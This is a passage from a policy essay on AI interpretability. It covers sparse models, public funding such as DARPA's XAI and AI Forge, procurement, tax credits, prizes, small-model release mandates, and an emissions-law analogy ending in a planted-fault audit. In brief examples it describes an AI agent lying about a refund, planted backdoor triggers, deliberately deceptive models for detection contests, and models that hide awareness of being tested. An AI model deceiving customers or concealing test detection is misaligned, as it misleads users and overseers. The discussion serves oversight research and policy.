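For example, an agent might tell a customer that it has paid a refund when it has not. The concepts behind its words could be "refunds" and "customer service", which would accurately account for each word without revealing that the agent was lying. The concept list is also not designed mainly to detect misconduct, and only 8 of its 33,732 labels concern alignment.

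Weight-sparse models are readable at a much deeper level, but they have a similar problem. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them. The parts of the bracket-counting circuit have at least 283 connections. Someone who knows how a part works in one task may not know what else it does. Gao and colleagues accept that complex behaviour in more capable models would produce extremely large circuits, and that some of that behaviour may have no simple description.

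They reply that a small, readable model could still help people understand a large one. The bracket mistake is a modest example, which they found in a sparse model and then confirmed in ordinary models. They would like to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, and look for mechanisms that larger models share. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A sparse equivalent would exceed the EU's threshold if it took 100 times as many operations, and California's if it took 1,000 times as many, although modern training methods should reduce the total.

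The researchers have also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one by training the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate the activations of one model into those of the other. They gave the ordinary model text that began with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's signal from double to single, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to end the text with a single quotation mark. A second test, on how to end a line of code, had a weaker effect. The ordinary model in both tests had only four layers.

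To save computing power, Gao and colleagues suggest building a sparse counterpart for only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. A lab could then study how the counterpart deceives and look for the same mechanism in its large model. But the lab would miss any way of deceiving that the counterpart had not learned.

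## Public money, purchasing and proposed mandates for interpretability

Few customers pay extra for interpretable models, so a government that wants them may have to fund the research, reward the labs that do it, or require interpretability by law. The US government has already tried funding the research on a large scale.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, ran the Explainable AI (XAI) programme from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the goal as AI that users could understand and "appropriately" trust. Eleven teams from universities and companies built the systems, and another team studied the psychology of explanation. Some systems had to explain their recommendations to an intelligence analyst, while others had to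 explain to an operator why an autonomous vehicle had acted as it did in a simulated mission.

DARPA's budget requests to Congress show roughly what this cost. *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) lists $11.1 million for fiscal year 2017. The 2019 edition lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. These total about $73 million over four years, though DARPA may not have received the full amount for 2020, since it received about $3 million less than the $22 million it requested for 2019.

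Some teams built readable models, some trained networks to produce explanations, and some approximated a black box from the outside. Turek's 2021 DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, give examples of explanation methods that improved a system. One method checked whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training and corrected some of its mistakes, which raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Another tool helped people find classifiers sabotaged with a hidden trigger. In September 2020, a person using this tool did better than the automated detectors of the time.

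The programme also tested explanations on about 12,700 people, most of whom took part without supervision, for instance through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of reading them could make it worse. In one study, radiologists were better at predicting an algorithm's diagnosis of a collapsed lung than at predicting whether the patient had one. They had learned how the algorithm behaved, but this did not make them better at the diagnosis.

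Turek also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. This conflicts with the earlier experiments on AI advice, in which written explanations did not help people reject bad advice. Task difficulty may account for the difference, but a regulator could not safely assume that explanations will protect people from an AI's mistakes.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, one team's account of its work in the programme, is more pessimistic. The team found that many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and hard to explain. People also formed faulty ideas of how the agents worked.

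The programme's most visible legacy is a public collection of software, the Explainable AI Toolkit, which XAITK still hosts. In 2018, DARPA described Assured Autonomy, its programme on safety guarantees for learning systems, as an outgrowth of XAI. The practice of testing explanations on people did not spread far. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* describes a large review of the field in which fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI included such tests.

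There is little sign that XAI made commercial models more interpretable. DARPA paid for research, but nothing in the programme gave companies a reason to use the results. The timing was also unlucky, because the teams worked mainly on image classifiers and simulated agents, and ChatGPT appeared the year after the programme ended.

### What the AI Action Plan has paid for

The Trump administration returned to the subject in July 2025 with America's AI Action Plan. According to the plan, as quoted by Breaking Defense, unpredictable models are hard to use in defence "or other applications where lives are at stake". The plan directed DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, AI control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it misbehaves) and robustness to attack, but set no budget.

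DARPA runs the AI Forge programme with the National Science Foundation, in collaboration with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agencies held a workshop with eight frontier companies in January 2026 and published a research agenda in June. DARPA's *AI Forge report* (2026) says the programme should reduce the risk of early research so that the companies will invest in that research themselves. Universities will lead the projects, and a non-profit will administer them. DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to its request for ideas.

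The agencies do not appear to have announced any awards by early December 2026, almost a year and a half after the Action Plan. The only figures for the size of the awards come from Granted AI, a grant-advice service, which puts a one-year project at $750,000 to $3 million and counts fifteen research challenges across the three areas. Funding one project per challenge would cost $11 million to $45 million a year. A third of that for interpretability would be $4 million to $15 million, less than XAI cost in most years.

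Other public funding is also modest. In 2024, NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for a service that lets researchers examine the internals of large open models. DARPA's CLARA programme supports work that is closer to designing readable systems than to inspecting opaque ones. According to Granted AI, it offers teams up to $2 million over two years to combine neural networks with logical rules that people can verify mathematically.

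Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly £66 million a year but does not appear to publish how much of it goes to interpretability. The institute also leads the Alignment Project, a research fund that covers interpretability among other subjects. The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million and grew to about £27 million in 2026. Some of the money is private, since Anthropic and OpenAI are among the backers.

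The labs do not publish their interpretability budgets either, so only a rough comparison is possible. Anthropic reported devoting 6% of its research computing to safety in a sample week. If a lab spent $5 billion a year on research computing and devoted the same share to safety, that would be $300 million, or 20 times the upper estimate for interpretability under AI Forge. Goodfire's $50 million funding round was about twice what DARPA requested for XAI in the program's most expensive year on record.

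Public money can pay for work that labs would neglect or keep to themselves. But a university team with $3 million cannot examine a frontier model's activations unless the lab gives it access.

### Research agreements and purchasing

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* suggests getting that access through research agreements that federal agencies would sign with labs and interpretability organisations. Government experts would attack a model to find weaknesses that matter for national security, and researchers would then use interpretability to repair them.

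For example, the attackers might get a model to output part of a secret blueprint from its training data. Researchers would look for where the model stores the text and try to remove it, and the attackers would then try to extract it again. The result would be clear because the model either outputs the text or doesn't. A drawback, according to the memo, is that today's methods for deleting knowledge can damage the model's other abilities, so the agency would have to test those too.

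An agreement lowers the lab's interpretability costs by splitting the work with the agency, and gives the lab expertise on classified threats that it could not hire. The lab could game the agreement by offering an old model, or by fixing the leak with a filter that blocks the blueprint and calling this interpretability. The agreement could rule out the old model by naming the version to be tested. The agency might accept the filter, since it mainly wants the leak to stop.

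The memo also proposes that agencies buying AI for high-stakes uses favor interpretable systems by adding an amount for the risk of opacity to a bid's price. Suppose one lab offers an opaque model for $10 million and another offers a more interpretable one for $11 million. If the agency adds $2 million for the first model's opacity, that bid is treated as $12 million and the more interpretable model wins.

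The agency then has to justify the $2 million. According to the memo, the preference requires ranking systems by interpretability, and defining such a ranking is "currently challenging". Without a sound ranking, the contract could go to the lab with the most persuasive diagrams, even if its system is not the most interpretable. A lab could also build a small readable model for the government and keep selling its usual one to everyone else.

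Federal contracts may also be too small to change a lab's main product. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four frontier labs contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is 1% of annual sales for a lab with $20 billion in revenue. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) gives more weight to federal purchasing and cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War as evidence of its power. But the department was pressing Anthropic to drop limits on military uses of Claude, so the dispute suggests that a government can also use its purchasing power to weaken a lab's safeguards.

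### A tax credit for safety research

A tax credit can encourage interpretability research at labs that sell little to the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25% credit for spending on eight kinds of research, including transparency, which covers interpretability. To qualify, a lab would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public safety framework. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

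In the invented example from the start, interpretability cost a lab 10 units and left it 4 units worse off. A 25% credit would return 2.5 units, leaving the lab 1.5 units worse off. Only a credit above 40% would change that lab's decision, though 25% would be enough for a lab closer to breaking even.

The proposal is also unclear about how much a lab would receive. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel imagines a lab with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research, and treats a quarter of the research spending, $10 million, as income exempt from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, that exemption saves the lab $2.1 million, or about 5% of its qualifying research spending. An ordinary tax credit would save it the whole $10 million.

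The rule about the previous year's spending leaves another gap. Haykel says it ensures the credit rewards new research, but the example applies the 25% to the full $40 million. A lab that had spent $39 million the year before could collect the same benefit for $1 million of extra research. A lab could also alternate its spending between $20 million and $60 million, and qualify every second year without raising its average. Congress could prevent both by paying only for spending above a multi-year average.

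It would be harder to stop a lab from relabelling ordinary work. Engineers who debug a model to make it sell better also learn something about how it works, so the lab could book their salaries as transparency research. The publication rule helps a little because the lab would have to show some findings, but tax officials would still have to judge whether those findings explained anything. A lab could also collect the credit for research on data privacy or security, which its customers already want, and spend nothing on interpretability.

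Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, supports a similar credit and is less worried about gaming. He argues that labs already spend so much on making models more capable that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would make no economic sense. This is a fair reply to the concern that the credit would speed up the race, but it doesn't address relabelling, which requires no scheme and costs the lab almost nothing.

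He takes the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 as his model, which gave companies tax credits for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of such drugs have since won approval. But the Food and Drug Administration tests whether a drug works before a company can sell it, and nobody does the equivalent for interpretability methods.

### Prizes, certificates and medals

A prize avoids some of these problems because it pays for results rather than for spending. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, plans a contest in which red teams produce models that deceive and blue teams try to detect the deception. The blue teams will not know in advance what they are looking for, so they cannot win with a tool built for one known fault.

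A government could copy the format with a larger prize. The prize would add to a lab's private benefit from research only if the lab expected to win. Contestants might also become good at finding the deception that red teams tend to plant but remain poor at finding deception that arises by accident. The organisers could reduce this problem by using models whose faults arose during ordinary training and were discovered only later.

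Arbel would also give a tax credit of perhaps 10% to businesses that buy AI services with a safety certificate, which would cover "interpretability of core reasoning" among other things. Foreign labs would want their American customers to get the credit, so it could influence companies that US law does not reach. Arbel compares it to tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances, which led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products. Electricity use is easy to measure, but no test yet exists for certifying interpretability, and labs would press for an easy one.

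He also proposes a presidential medal and a public safety leaderboard, and claims that prestige "cannot be reliably fabricated". His evidence includes a workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But members have to meet the programme's standards to join, so they were probably safer to begin with. Arbel also notes elsewhere in the essay that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so the most capable lab might top the leaderboard without doing any more for safety than its rivals.

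### A duty to release small models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any lab that releases a frontier model to also publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have a similar architecture and 0.5% to 5% of the large model's parameters. The lab would train it on the same data and then teach it to imitate the large model (distillation). Anyone could download the analog and study its internals. The mandate would not require anyone to define interpretability.

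The rule would make interpretability work cheaper for outsiders without changing what the lab itself gains from interpretability. Inspectors could easily check that the lab had published a model of the right size under an open licence, but they would need the lab's records to confirm which data it used.

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, including three years of hosting. This is almost certainly too low, because they allow 5,700 GPU-hours for the initial training, whereas Steerling-8B, which is about the same size, took roughly 160,000. They argue that a lab can reuse its data and infrastructure, but this does not reduce the computation that training requires. A model with 5% of the parameters, trained on the same text, needs about 5% of the computation. If the large model cost $1 billion to train, the analog would cost between $5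 million and $50 million, which a frontier lab could still afford.

The proposal's value depends on whether findings about a small model also hold for a large one. The best evidence comes from steering vectors, patterns that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Oozeer and colleagues found a vector that disabled a planted trigger in a model with half a billion parameters, then trained a small network to translate it for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The translated vectors cut the trigger's success rate in the larger models from about 100% to under 5%, within two percentage points of the rate achieved by vectors made for those models. Lee and colleagues moved vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, and the effects closely matched those of the larger model's own vectors.

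These results are encouraging, but the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, and under the proposed rule it would be 20 to 200 times larger. Oozeer also co-wrote the proposal with colleagues at the AI company Martian, so part of the evidence comes from the people proposing the rule. Fitting the translation between the two models also requires running the large one, which outsiders could not do without the lab's help.

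The paper overstates another of its arguments. It claims that GPT-4 recovered over 90% of its performance on standard benchmarks when researchers trained it on a small GPT-2 model's answers. The original OpenAI study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), reported that GPT-4 trained this way came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which is a weaker result.

The most worrying behaviour may not appear in a small model. For instance, an analog may be too weak to detect signs that it is being tested, so nobody could use it to study how the large model conceals that it has detected them. A lab could also give the analog extra safety training before release. Outsiders would then study an unusually well-behaved model and learn little about the one customers use.

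### How the law forced cleaner cars

None of these proposals would require a lab to make its frontier model interpretable. Amodei objected in 2025 that nobody knew what such a law should require. However, legislators sometimes demand things that nobody yet knows how to make. American limits on car exhaust are the classic example of such a "technology-forcing" rule.

In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut three pollutants by about 90% within five or six years. The companies protested that they did not have the technology. A carmaker that sold cars over the limit faced a fine of up to $10,000 per car, more than most new cars cost.

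| Pollutant | Limit, in grams per mile | Original deadline (model year) | When the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | From 1994, after a looser limit of 1.0 in 1981 |

The fine was so large that enforcing it might have shut down the industry, which made the threat hard to believe. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused a delay in 1972, but a court made it reconsider, and in 1973 it gave the companies another year. Congress postponed the limits again in 1974 and 1977, and the EPA did so in 1975.

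The law still worked. When the EPA granted the first delay, it set temporary limits strict enough that carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most 1975 models. These converters turn much of the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in exhaust into carbon dioxide and water, and later versions also reduced nitrogen oxides. According to the EPA, new cars are now about 99% cleaner than 1970 models for common pollutants.

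A law that forced labs to use weight-sparse models might also have to involve chipmakers, because today's chips run such models slowly. Catalytic converters raised a similar problem. Lead ruins them, so the government also had to make filling stations sell unleaded petrol.

### What regulators could measure

Carmakers did not know how to meet the emissions limits, but laboratories could test whether a car met them. A technician ran the car on rollers through a fixed cycle of speeds, collected the exhaust and weighed the pollutants. Another laboratory would get about the same result. Congress therefore didn't have to choose a technology, and Honda met the original 1975 limits with a new engine design and no catalytic converter.

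Legislators have no number for interpretability comparable to an emissions limit of "0.41 grams per mile". The measures that OpenAI and Guide Labs use are helpful to the researchers who designed them, but a company required to meet a legal minimum could easily exploit them. For example, it could raise Steerling's 88% by adding concepts that nobody can name.

Carmakers were also developing a known idea, because inventors had been working on catalytic converters for cars since the 1950s. Arbel makes a similar point with seat belts. Volvo made its three-point belt standard nine years before federal law required belts in new cars, but, he writes, "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI". Interpretability researchers have many promising tools, but have not shown that any of them can reliably find hidden faults in a frontier model.

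Congress's exhaust limits also targeted the harm itself and did not require carmakers to explain combustion. Interpretability is only a means to safety, so a lab could meet an interpretability standard with a model that was readable but dangerous.

Amodei's objection therefore holds against a law requiring models to be interpretable, but is weaker against one requiring labs to take a test.

### A possible first standard

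A workable standard could build on the planted-flaw test suggested earlier for Anthropic's 2027 goal. An independent body would plant a different fault in each of 20 copies of a lab's new model and mix in 20 sound copies, so that the lab could not get a perfect score by calling every copy faulty. The lab would then have to identify the faulty copies and say what was wrong with each. At three person-weeks per copy, roughly the effort Anthropic put into examining Claude Opus 4.6, the test would take a little over two person-years of work, which a frontier lab could staff.

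At first, the law could require the lab to take the test and publish the results, without setting a pass mark. A pass mark would be premature partly because a test with only 20 faults is imprecise. If the lab found 12 of them, it would score 60%, but its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If it found 60 of 100 faults, the range would narrow to between 50% and 70%. Regulators would need larger or repeated tests before they could fairly fine a lab for falling below 50%.

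California's early car exhaust rules suggest how a government could introduce a pass mark for interpretability. The state made exhaust controls compulsory once it had approved at least two working devices. In 1964 it approved four, all from independent suppliers, and carmakers then found they could fit their own controls to 1966 models, a year earlier than they had said was possible. A legislature could similarly set a pass mark that took effect only after two independent teams had reached it on a frontier model. Companies such as Goodfire would have a strong reason to try, because success would create a market for their tools.

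This design would also give labs a reason to hold back, since each would benefit if nobody showed that a stricter standard was achievable. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. Independent suppliers would weaken this incentive only if labs gave them access to frontier models, so the law would have to require that access too.

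Companies can game even a good measurement. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected official tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers uncovered this by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. A lab's scanning tools could similarly detect planted faults but miss real ones that matter. To check for this, the law could require labs to record the result of every scan before release. After a serious incident, investigators could look up whether the scan had found any sign of the problem, and over several years the records would show how often scans missed real faults.

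Legislators would still have to decide whether the lab may use any method to find the faults or only methods that examine the model's internals. If they allow any method and behavioural tests find more faults, a lab could sensibly stop paying for interpretability. Restricting the methods would protect interpretability research but could also make labs spend money on weaker tools. The safer choice is to allow every method and require a separate score for each, so the public can see whether examining the internals finds faults that other tests miss.
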